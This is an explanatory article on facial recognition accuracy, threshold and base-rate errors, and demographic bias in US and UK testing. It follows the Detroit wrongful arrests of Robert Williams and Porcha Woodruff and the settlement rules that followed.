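# Over-trust in facial recognition and the responsibility of those who act on a match

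## How a face search works and what its score means

Facial recognition software measures how alike two photographs of faces are. People use it to unlock phones, border gates use it to compare travellers with their passports, and police use it to identify people in security video. Work on it began in the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe's system needed a person to mark the features of each face by hand. Takeo Kanade presented the first fully automatic version in 1973. Over the past decade developers have moved to neural networks, programs that engineers tune on huge numbers of labelled examples, and accuracy has risen steeply.

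Similarity between two faces does not by itself establish identity, because different people can look alike. Yet police officers, shop staff and border agents have treated the software's output as proof of who someone is, sometimes with no other evidence. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to mistaken face matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

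### From photograph to similarity score

A search starts with a probe image, a photograph of the person to be identified. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides the software into three parts. A detector finds the face, then straightens and resizes it. A feature extractor, now a neural network, turns the pixels into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. A comparator takes two templates and computes a similarity score, a number that measures how alike the templates are.

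Resizing removes much of the image's detail, because most networks take in a square of between 112 and 256 pixels a side. That is too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs. Scars and moles that a careful human examiner could use to tell two people apart often disappear too.

Engineers train the network on photographs labeled with identities. They adjust its internal numbers until pictures of the same person produce templates that lie close together and pictures of different people produce templates that lie far apart. The comparator can then treat each template as a point in a many-dimensional space and measure the distance or angle between two points. By convention, a higher score means a closer likeness.

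Unlike a correctly typed password, two photographs of the same face never match exactly, because the light, the expression and the angle of the head all change. The software can therefore only give a score for how similar they are. A low score may mean that the photographs show different people, or that they show the same person but one is blurred.

### One-to-one checks, database searches and live cameras

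In a one-to-one check, the software compares the probe image with a single stored photograph. At a passport gate, for example, the traveller claims an identity, stands still and looks into the camera, and the system tests only that claim.

A one-to-many search compares the probe image with every photograph in a database and ranks the results by similarity score. The people in the most similar photographs are the candidates. The database may hold booking photographs, driving licence pictures or images scraped from the internet. The UK's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In a retrospective search, police use a stored image, such as a frame of security video, after the event. An officer can also photograph somebody in the street with a phone and search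 immediately.

In live facial recognition, cameras film people as they walk past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police or a shop is looking for. This is in effect a new one-to-many search for each passer-by, and very few passers-by are on the list.

### The threshold and the two errors

The software reports a match only when the score is above a threshold, which the system's owner sets, often on the vendor's advice. Any threshold can produce false matches, where the software matches photographs of two different people, and missed matches, where it fails to connect two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Engineers describe how strict a threshold is by its false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the software reports as matches.

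For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), scientists in Britain used Idemia's software to search a database of about 180,000 images with good-quality photographs of 401 volunteers. With the threshold anywhere between 3052 and 3981, the software found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody for those who were not. At 2010, 5 per cent of searches for people who were not in the database returned somebody, and at 7727, 5 per cent of searches for people who were in it failed to find them. The error-free range between 3052 and 3981 depended on clear photographs. The Laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality, so police may have to adjust the threshold to suit the kind of image they have.

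Setting the threshold is a matter of policy as much as engineering. In September 2024 British police leaders learned of a review of their national search system. It found that the system was more likely to suggest a wrong person when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or anyone no older than 40. In response, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, DESIblitz reported, citing council documents that *The Guardian* had described. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the Council reversed the change the following month. The two percentages include both right and wrong candidates, so they do not show how many culprits the higher threshold would have missed.

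Many criminal investigations use no threshold. The operator chooses the length of the list, and the software returns that number of the most similar faces, however weak the likeness. The New York Police Department's system produced a list of 200 or more, according to an expert statement made available by NACDL (2019), the US association of criminal defence lawyers. If a list shows 200 different people, at least 199 of them are not the person in the probe image.

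Investigators accept such lists because a poor photograph can push the right person far down the ranking. The National Academies describe a test in which researchers searched a heavily blurred picture against 12 million others. Only two of the algorithms found the true match, and they ranked it 16th and 42nd. A strict threshold would probably have excluded it. But using a list means that a reviewer, the person who looks at the software's result and decides whether two faces belong to one person, must correctly reject everyone else on it.

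### Why a "93 per cent match" is not a 93 per cent chance

The National Academies say that similarity scores are not probabilities and that no standard governs what they mean. Some systems display the score as a percentage, such as "Match 96.03%", an example from NACDL's statement. A figure of 93 per cent, such as the one in the arrest of Robert Dillon in Florida, is easy to misread as a 93 in 100 chance that the police have the right man.

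Each developer sets its own scale for scores. Some scales run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100, from 2 to 3, or from 0 to 19,000. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the scores four algorithms produced for the same two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. Two recent algorithms produced 6803.72 and 0.4118, each a strong match on its own scale. Two algorithms from 2014 produced 2521 and 0.562, and both failed to match the photographs. Anyone who read 0.4118 as "41 per cent" and 0.562 as "56 per cent" would have mistaken the failed match for the stronger one.

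The percentages that vendors attach to thresholds mislead in the same way. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition software at its default "confidence threshold" of 80 per cent, it matched 28 members of Congress to booking photographs of other people. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99 per cent for uses such as law enforcement. The Federation of American Scientists, which recounts the dispute, cautions that such confidence levels may not correspond to the true probability that a match is correct.

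Rescaling the score would not solve the problem, because in most systems the score depends only on the two photographs being compared. The chance that a candidate is the culprit also depends on how many people the software compared, whether the culprit was among them, and what else the police know. The same pair of faces can get the same score in a database of one thousand people as in one of ten million, but a chance lookalike is much more likely to turn up in the larger database.

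### When the culprit is not in the database

According to the National Academies, the main source of false matches is searching for someone who has no photograph in the database. Without a threshold, or minimum score, the software still returns a list of candidates, and every name on it is wrong. A threshold reduces these false matches but does not eliminate them. In one test, researchers placed a photograph of a woman among 12 million unrelated ones and searched with a picture of her sister. Every algorithm ranked the wrong sister first, with a higher score than searches of unrelated people produced.

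A bigger database makes a close lookalike more likely. The National Academies compare this with height. The tallest person in a sample of 10,000 will be taller than the tallest in a sample of 1,000, though not by much. The highest score among people other than the one being searched for likewise rises slowly as a database grows.

Police usually cannot tell before a search whether the person they want is in the database, and the software cannot reliably show it. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, looked for a sign that the person is there. They ran each search through ten networks of the same design, trained from different starting points, against photographs of 12,926 men. When the man in a clear probe image was in the database, the ten networks almost always ranked the same person first. When he was absent,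 they ranked 4.3 different men first on average. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in roughly 6 per cent of the searches for absent men all ten networks ranked the same wrong man first.

The same experiments showed that a fixed threshold can fail when image quality drops. Pangelinan and colleagues set a threshold using clear photographs and kept it the same as they degraded the probe images. When the images were badly degraded, the system recognised fewer than 2 per cent of the men who were in the database.

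### A worked example

Suppose that police search a frame of video against 10 million photographs, one each of 10 million people, with a threshold whose false match rate is one in a million. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong candidates to expect:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

A search of about 10 million photographs with a false match rate of one in a million is almost certain to return at least one false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula for this probability, 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate and N is the number of photographs. The result here is 99.995 per cent. In a one-to-one check at the same setting, an impostor would get through once in a million attempts.

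Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the culprit is in the database and, if so, a 95 per cent chance that the search finds them. Each search then returns an average of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 right candidates, along with 10 wrong ones. Across many such searches, the share of candidates who are right is 0.475 ÷ 10.475, or 4.5 per cent, which is about one in 22.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, gives the same answer and shows why it is so low. Before the search, any one person in the database has a 1 in 20 million chance of being the culprit. A match is powerful evidence, because it is 950,000 times as likely for the culprit (0.95) as for somebody else (0.000001). But the odds against the matched person started at about 20 million to 1, and dividing by 950,000 still leaves them at about 21 to 1.

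A stricter threshold reduces false matches but makes the search more likely to miss the culprit. In the table below, the chances of finding the culprit in the lower two rows are invented to illustrate this trade-off.

| False match rate | Chance of finding a culprit who is in the database | Wrong candidates expected | Right candidates expected | Share of candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
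| 1 in 1 million | 95% | 10 | 0.475 | 1 in 22 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 1 | 0.45 | about 1 in 3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80% | 0.1 | 0.40 | 4 in 5 |

Real systems can go only so far down this table. The National Academies report that in very large databases, even the best algorithms cannot reach very low false match rates without missing so many true matches that the search becomes useless. Identical twins are much of the reason, because they make up about 0.4 per cent of US births and current software cannot tell them apart.

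The calculation assumes that a search consists of 10 million separate comparisons. NIST says most search algorithms work this way, though a significant minority do not, and some of those hold the number of false matches steady as the database grows. The calculation also assumes that every pair of strangers has the same chance of a false match, but measured rates differ with age, sex, ancestry and image quality. The figures of 50 and 95 per cent are only illustrative.

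It also ignores the ranking, which makes the software look worse than it is, because the top candidate is more likely to be the culprit than the tenth. But even if the culprit ranked first whenever the search found him, the top candidate would be the culprit in only 47.5 per cent of searches. In the rest, the culprit is not on the list and the top candidate is a lookalike.

Other evidence can change the odds greatly in either direction. Suppose phone records place a candidate near the scene at the time of the crime. If the culprit's records would certainly show this, and so would those of one in a thousand other people in the database, the odds that the candidate is the culprit change from 21 to 1 against to about 48 to 1 in favour, a probability of 98 per cent. A reliable record that the candidate was in another state at the time reduces the probability to nearly zero, whatever the similarity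 score.

Evidence that relies on the same likeness adds much less. A wrong candidate is on the list because he resembles the culprit, so a witness may well pick him out. If a witness would choose the true culprit 60 per cent of the time and the lookalike 30 per cent of the time (again invented figures), the choice only doubles the odds, raising the chance of a correct identification from 4.5 to about 9 per cent. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, using sets of six photographs that each included the closest wrong match from a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. With larger databases, participants identified the wrong person more often and more confidently.

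### Acting on a match

Over-trust means relying on a system more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Leading software finds the right entry in 99.9 per cent of searches when both photographs are good mugshots and the person is in the database. An officer who assumes the same accuracy for a grainy video frame of a stranger over-trusts the software.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. For example, a detective may never check where a matched suspect was on the day of the crime. Automation bias is one cause of over-trust. Another is misreading a similarity score as a probability, which needs a different remedy.

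Corroboration is evidence of identity that does not come from the face match. Phone records and fingerprints qualify, but a reviewer's opinion that the two faces look the same does not. A witness's choice of the candidate from a photo lineup is doubtful corroboration at best, for the reason Argueta and colleagues demonstrated. Since 2026, Indiana law has barred the state's police from holding a lineup for a suspect they found through facial recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

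US law requires probable cause, a reasonable ground for suspicion, before an arrest. This standard is much lower than proof at trial, but one chance in 22 is weak grounds for meeting it. The US Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security advise police to treat a candidate as a lead, and never to identify or arrest somebody based on the search alone. Most American agencies say the same in their rules, according to Garvie (2023), who quotes the notice at the head of Michigan State Police reports: "This document is not a positive identification."

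People also make the opposite error and override the software when it is right. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which reviewers sometimes did this, as well as letting wrong decisions through, especially when the images were poor. A border officer who rejects a correct match turns back a genuine traveller, and a detective who dismisses a correct candidate may leave an offender free or keep an innocent person under suspicion.

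## How often the software errs, and for whom

Most published figures on the accuracy of face search come from NIST. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. In the largest one-to-many test, the software searches mugshots of 12 million people.

NIST measures how often a search for someone in the database fails to find them (the miss rate) and how often a search for someone not in the database returns a candidate (the false positive rate). The false positive rate differs from the false match rate, which is calculated per comparison rather than per search.

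### Good photographs and poor ones

The leading software rarely fails on good photographs. Around the start of 2025, SenseTime's algorithm missed 0.10 per cent of the people it should have found and NEC's missed 0.15 per cent, both at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor that ranked first in NIST's latest mugshot searches, says its new software makes over 40 per cent fewer errors on visa and border photographs than the version it submitted in 2025. Edakoth and colleagues put the miss rate of modern software below 1 per cent, at a false match rate below one in a million, in one-to-one checks on the kinds of images governments use.

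These rates depend heavily on the photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came from mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Grother says a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image falls within the "capture envelope". The envelope covers head angle, lighting, expression, resolution, blur, compression and anything that hides part of the face. Even then he adds caveats, including twins and demographic differences.

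A frame of security video can fail several of these conditions at once. The camera may be mounted above head height, and the person may be moving and wearing a cap, with a face that fills only a few dozen pixels of a compressed image. The software then misses more people. SenseTime's algorithm, which missed one person in 1,000 on good mugshots, failed about one time in 20 when the head was turned well away from the camera. NIST (2019) found that in at least 5 per cent of images the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide.

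Poor images can also raise the scores of the wrong people. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels scoring highly against a larger photograph of someone else, and both error rates rising as the head turns. A threshold that allows one false match in a million on passport photographs may therefore allow many more on video frames. The police cannot assume that a high score makes up for a poor image.

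The software can now handle images that it would have failed on a few years ago. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and searched for it with photographs from other years. In the 2026 version of this demonstration, the algorithms ranked him first with a high score even from a picture in full profile. Some searches still failed, including one in which he did not appear in the top 50. Because the photographs are all of one man, they show what is possible rather than how often it happens. Grother lists very poor image quality, long-term ageing, injury and children's faces as the main remaining causes of error.

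*NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes NIST's separate programme for people who are not posing for the camera. A laboratory test of video is a better guide to police work than a mugshot test, but it cannot reproduce the mix of images that investigators submit. In Britain, inspectors found that police forces often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used face searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The error rate of real police searches there is therefore unknown.

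### NIST's tests by race, sex and age

In 2019 NIST published a large study of how errors differ between demographic groups. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) describes three search experiments on mugshots, each meant to isolate one demographic factor. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes additional searches for Asian, Black and white men and women in databases of 1.6 million and 12 million people, with a comparison of the scores of the candidates returned. Across the study, false match rates in one-to-one comparisons often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the algorithm. They were generally higher for people of African and East Asian origin than for Eastern Europeans, and higher for women than for men.

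Those algorithms are now seven years old, but some newer ones still have large gaps. Grother's 2026 talk includes results for a one-to-one algorithm from the company Innovatrics, tested on men aged 20 to 35 with the same threshold for everyone. The false match rates below are for pairs of men born in the same country.

| Country of birth of both men | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
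| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Kenya | 1 in 2,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

Two Ghanaian men were about 15 times as likely to produce a false match as two Polish men. A Polish man and a Ghanaian man did so about once in a million comparisons, or less often. False matches therefore mostly affect people who share the origin, sex and age of the person in the probe image. An average over random pairs from the whole world includes many people who are easy to tell apart, so it understates the risk within a group.

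One explanation is the training data. A network trained on few faces from a group learns less about what distinguishes the group's members, so it places their templates closer together. The gap varies a great deal from one algorithm to another, so a police force needs results for the version it runs, at the threshold it uses.

### The Police National Database

British police had such results for the software they use for national searches, made by the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same 401 volunteers as in its Idemia test, searching a database of about 180,000 images (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The custody photographs added to the database were divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men.

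When the volunteer was in the database and the scientists applied no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, with almost perfect results for every group. Differences between groups appeared when the volunteer was not in the database. The table gives the share of those searches that returned somebody and the share of people in the database whom the software found at the same threshold.

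| Threshold | People found | False positives, all | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
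| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent, roughly 100 times the rate for white women and about 25 times the rate for Black men. A single figure for Black people would therefore hide most of the difference. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2 per cent) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1 per cent). The test included only 60 Black women, and the standard error on their rate is 2.6 percentage points, so the exact multiple is uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

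Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives in this test but created a different inequality, because the software then found 99 per cent of the Asian men in the database and only 83 per cent of the Black men. A missed match mainly affects the investigation and the victim of the crime, while a false positive, as the Laboratory points out, affects somebody whose photograph is in the database and who may become a suspect.

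Liberty Investigates reported that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to say which threshold police use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives a clue, stating that at the operational setting the software finds more than 99 per cent of people who are in the database. In the Laboratory's results, the software does that only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large. But the real database is more than 100 times the size of the test database, and police images are often worse than the volunteers' photographs, so the percentages in the table do not apply directly to police searches.

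### What police and government did

Police chiefs raised the threshold after they learned of these results. They lowered it again when forces complained of fewer leads, even though their own documents said the higher setting "significantly reduces the impact of bias".

Home Office ministers had known of the problem since October 2024, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the government published the test only in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had heard of it just the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Liberty Investigates found that Home Office tests in 2022 had already reported more false positives for women than for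 men and uneven performance across racial groups.

The police were also using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software for the national database when version 5.9 was available, and the company says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has instead bought an Idemia algorithm, which made no errors for any group within a range of thresholds in the Laboratory's test. That is a large improvement, but a test on clear photographs cannot show that the software will treat everyone equally when police search the full database with frames of security video.

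The Home Office also had police training and guidance reissued, and asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. The inspectors reported in 2026, before the Idemia replacement was in place. They could not say for certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, according to Biometric Update. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but their records are poor, so this is weak reassurance. The inspectors also found officers uploading blurred photographs and frames with several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*.

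In the meantime the Home Office requires a trained operator and then an investigating officer to look at every potential match, and says it is confident that this protects the public from the bias. But people also match some groups' faces less accurately. In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021) asked 545 members of the public to pick out a person from nine photographs of people of the same sex and skin type, and to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The participants were less accurate with women and with dark-skinned people, and more accurate with faces that resembled their own. Academic algorithms showed biases of about the same size. Commercial systems made too few errors on these questions for the researchers to detect any major disparity.

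The participants had no special training, so police operators may do better. But the software produces false positives most often for Black women, and these may be among the hardest for reviewers to reject. Checking matches by eye reduces the number of errors but does not necessarily make error rates equal across groups.

### Why Essex Police paused its cameras

In March 2026 the ICO revealed that Essex Police had paused live facial recognition (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The force had used it since summer 2024. It paused the cameras because of a University of Cambridge study, whose finding differed from the one about the national database. The study found that the cameras were 27 per cent more likely to identify Black people correctly than people of other ethnicities, according to The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm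 Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026).

The study concerned people who were on the watchlist. If a Black man and a white man were both wanted and walked past the camera, the software was more likely to recognise the Black man. This is unfair even though neither match is false, because the police catch one group more reliably than the other for the same conduct. Finding out whether innocent Black passers-by were also more likely to be mistaken for somebody else would require a separate measurement.

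The Daily Perspective reported that a second independent assessment did not find significant bias. Woodward reported in *Police tweak 'biased' facial recognition software* that the force updated its software and said it was confident about using the cameras again. This mixed evidence made it reasonable to pause and investigate, but it falls well short of proving that the system was biased in every setting.

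The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 evaluation of the NEC live facial recognition software used by other British forces did find a gap in false positives, which again depended on the threshold. Computer Weekly reported that a significant imbalance began to appear when the threshold fell to 0.58 and 0.56, with more false positives for Black people than for Asian or white people.

### Three sources of unequal harm

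Unequal false match rates come from the software, and a better algorithm can remove them. A stricter threshold can also make them negligible, but it causes more missed matches. The Laboratory's results suggest that Idemia's software achieves this on good photographs.

A database in which some groups are over-represented causes unequal harm even when the software treats everybody alike. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of the population but 30 per cent of the people in a custody database, and every pair of strangers has the same chance of a false match. The group then suffers 30 per cent of the false matches. Its members are almost four times as likely as other people to be wrongly matched:

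(0.30 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (0.70 ÷ 0.90) = 3.9

An algorithm that made 90 per cent fewer false matches would spare many people in both groups, but the ratio would stay at 3.9. Only changing who is in the database would change the ratio. In Britain, police could delete custody photographs they should no longer hold, since inspectors found some of these still available for searches.

Unequal police attention affects who is matched, because police choose whom to search for and where to put the cameras. False matches tend to fall on people who resemble the person in the probe image, so a force that searches for more young Black men will also wrongly match more young Black men. A more accurate algorithm would reduce those errors but would not change whom police search for. It would also make searches succeed more often, so a group that police watch more closely would face more correct matches for offences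 that go unpursued elsewhere. *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can’t Tell Black People Apart*, an opinion article by researchers in Scientific American, similarly argues that even error-free software could worsen racial inequality in policing. The researchers found that US agencies using facial recognition disproportionately arrest Black people. That association does not prove that the software is the cause, because agencies that adopt it may differ from others in many ways.

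The Laboratory's data show how two of these sources combine. At a threshold of 0.70, with the test database and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37 per cent of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4 per cent. Since the searches and the database were balanced, that gap came from the software. When the scientists reweighted the searches to match the people police arrest in England and Wales, Black women's share fell to 9 per cent and white men's rose to 29 per cent.

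The Laboratory concludes that the choice of probe images can matter more than algorithmic bias, but the reweighted figures still show the bias. Black women made up about 1 per cent of the arrests used in the calculation but 9 per cent of the wrong candidates, while white men made up 69 per cent of the arrests but 29 per cent of the wrong candidates.

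## Detroit: the arrest of Robert Williams and the rules that followed

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of the city, for a theft he had nothing to do with. It was the first publicly known US arrest based on a false facial recognition match. At least eight people handled the match before the arrest warrant was issued. Each had a chance to stop the process, though they did not all have the same facts.

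The details come from Williams's lawsuit against the city. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), prepared for Williams's lawyers, reconstructs the face search, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the police investigation. The city settled without admitting liability, so the complaint remains one side's account.

### From the video to the warrant

On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. He wore a baseball cap and had his back to the cameras for most of the two minutes he was inside, though a salesperson spoke to him face to face for about 25 seconds. The store's security contractor gave police five videos and three stills. The stills were dark and low-resolution, and the cap hid part of the man's face.

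In March 2019 a detective sent stills to the department's Crime Intelligence Unit and asked for a face search. The employee who received them could have rejected them as too poor, but the department had no policy on face searches and so no minimum standard for images. The employee passed the request to the Michigan State Police.

A state analyst used two algorithms to search 49 million photographs, including driving licences and mugshots. Each algorithm returned a fixed-length list of 243 candidates. One list had Williams's photograph from an expired licence in ninth place, and the other did not include him. Neither included his current licence photograph, which was also in the database. A separate search of an FBI system returned no candidates.

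The analyst therefore had several reasons to doubt that Williams was the thief, but picked him out by eye. In the notes, the analyst rated the probe image "poor" and listed the hairline, ears, eyebrows, jawline and overall face shape among the features that were not visible. A supervisor received the two photographs at noon on 11 March and approved the match at 12:04.

The report sent to Detroit carried the state's usual warning that it was not a positive identification, and also included a statement that it was not probable cause for an arrest. It left out the similarity score and the other candidates, and according to the complaint, nobody in Detroit asked for them. The Crime Intelligence Unit forwarded the report without comparing the faces.

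Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019 and had both the warning and the video. The complaint says the police also had a licence plate from other thefts they attributed to the same man, and nothing connected it to Williams. Williams was on his way home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, but Bussa did not check where he had been.

Shinola did not want to make its staff appear in court, so Bussa showed six photographs to a security consultant instead. She had seen the thief only in the same video, and she knew that a face search had already produced a match. She compared the photographs with a still she had brought, while Bussa stood a few feet away, and she chose Williams. Her choice did not corroborate the match, because it relied on the same poor images.

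Bussa wrote the warrant request that day, citing a facial recognition "hit" and the consultant's identification but not mentioning that she was not an eyewitness or that the probe image was blurred and dark. A sergeant from the timekeeping office, who had no investigative experience, signed it because none of Bussa's supervisors was in. A prosecutor and then a magistrate approved it without seeing the video.

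The prosecutor and the magistrate could have asked to see the picture, or asked what the consultant had witnessed. But the request they received appeared to include both a face match and an independent witness. The state examiners and Bussa are more responsible, because they had the images and could see how little they showed.

### The arrest and the dismissal

Officers arrested Williams on his front lawn on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters. By then Detroit's rules allowed face searches only for violent crimes and home invasions, so a detective could no longer have requested the search that led to his arrest. Nobody had checked the warrants based on older searches.

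Williams spent about 30 hours in jail. He told NPR, in KUOW's *The Computer Got It Wrong*, that detectives showed him the store images and he held one up to his face. A detective replied, "So I guess the computer got it wrong, too." That reply puts too much of the blame on the software, because it had ranked eight other photographs above his and a person chose him from the list.

Even so, Williams went home on bond with the charge pending. On 13 January the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video, and prosecutors dropped the case. They said they might charge him again if a witness from the store identified him, according to Criminal Legal News.

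James Craig, then the police chief, called the investigation "sloppy". He estimated that police who relied on the technology alone would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time.

### Porcha Woodruff and the limits of a second look

Detroit's police board approved the city's first policy on face searches in 2019. The policy required analysts to verify each match and a supervisor to approve it, and it barred arrests based on a match alone. These rules did not prevent the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes in its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

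A gunman stole a driver's car shortly after the driver dropped off a woman he had just met. The next day a woman returned the driver's phone to a petrol station, where a camera filmed her. Detective LaShauntia Oliver sent stills from that video for a facial recognition search. The stills were not high-definition, and a hat hid the woman's forehead and eyebrows. The search returned 73 candidates, from whom an investigator chose Woodruff. An analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The court found no evidence of how the investigator chose Woodruff from the 73 candidates.

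Police then put an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff in a lineup, and the driver picked her. The driver had spent hours with the suspect, unlike the consultant in the Shinola case, but a lookalike can mislead a real eyewitness too. Police also had a lead that did not depend on the face search. A man they had arrested in the stolen car said the woman was called Trinidad and was his Facebook friend.

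Before writing the warrant request, Oliver read Woodruff's criminal record, which listed a tattoo on her upper right arm. Oliver had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video, but she did not mention this in the request. A captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the request.

When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that police had the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Oliver told a superior and, at the hearing that day, a magistrate, who replied that only a prosecutor or judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff had contractions in her cell and went to hospital after her release that evening. She faced the charges for another 19 days.

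James White, Craig's successor as chief, blamed poor police work rather than the software, BridgeDetroit reported. Woodruff sued Oliver and lost in August 2025. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling" but held that Woodruff had not shown that probable cause was lacking or that Oliver had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate. The ACLU had argued that the face search tainted the lineup, but Levy did not decide that question because Woodruff had declined to adopt the argument. Woodruff's lawyer said he would appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

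### The 2024 settlement

In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (CBS News, *Detroit will pay $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*) and to follow detailed rules on face searches. The police had already adopted some of these rules after Woodruff sued. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) sets out the terms, which the court can enforce until June 2028. The police may not weaken them before then.

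Detroit police may run facial recognition searches only on still images, and only when investigating a violent crime or a serious home invasion. Examiners must reject unsuitable images. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve any match, much as two colleagues did in Woodruff's case.

Under the rules, only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a lineup, which excludes a witness like the Shinola consultant. Before a lineup, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one shows the suspect. The officer must present them one at a time and may not mention the face search. Witnesses must record how confident they are.

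The lineup also must not include the photograph that the search returned. This rule would not have helped Williams or Woodruff, because police used a different photograph of each of them and they still resembled the culprit. The requirement for other evidence protects people better.

Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a match and a lineup choice. They need further independent evidence, such as phone data or DNA, and written approval from two commanders. This rule would have blocked both warrants as the detectives wrote them.

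Detectives must attach the search report to any warrant request that names the matched person. The report must include the original probe image and any edited version, and list anything that might make the result unreliable. It must also state how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database and when each was taken. A magistrate reading such a report on Williams could have asked why his newer licence photograph had not matched.

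If prosecutors bring charges, the police must give them the search forms. Defence lawyers may then obtain the forms from the prosecution, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024). The settlement does not require police to tell the suspect directly.

All officers receive yearly training on the search and lineup rules. Detectives in units that use face searches take a fuller course on how the software works, how poor images affect it and why it is less accurate for people with darker skin.

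The police had 180 days to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a face search led to an arrest or a warrant. If they found no independent evidence for the arrest or warrant, they had to tell the prosecutor. They did not have to publish the findings or inform the person they had arrested.

### What has happened since

Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The department attributes the decline to the stricter rules.

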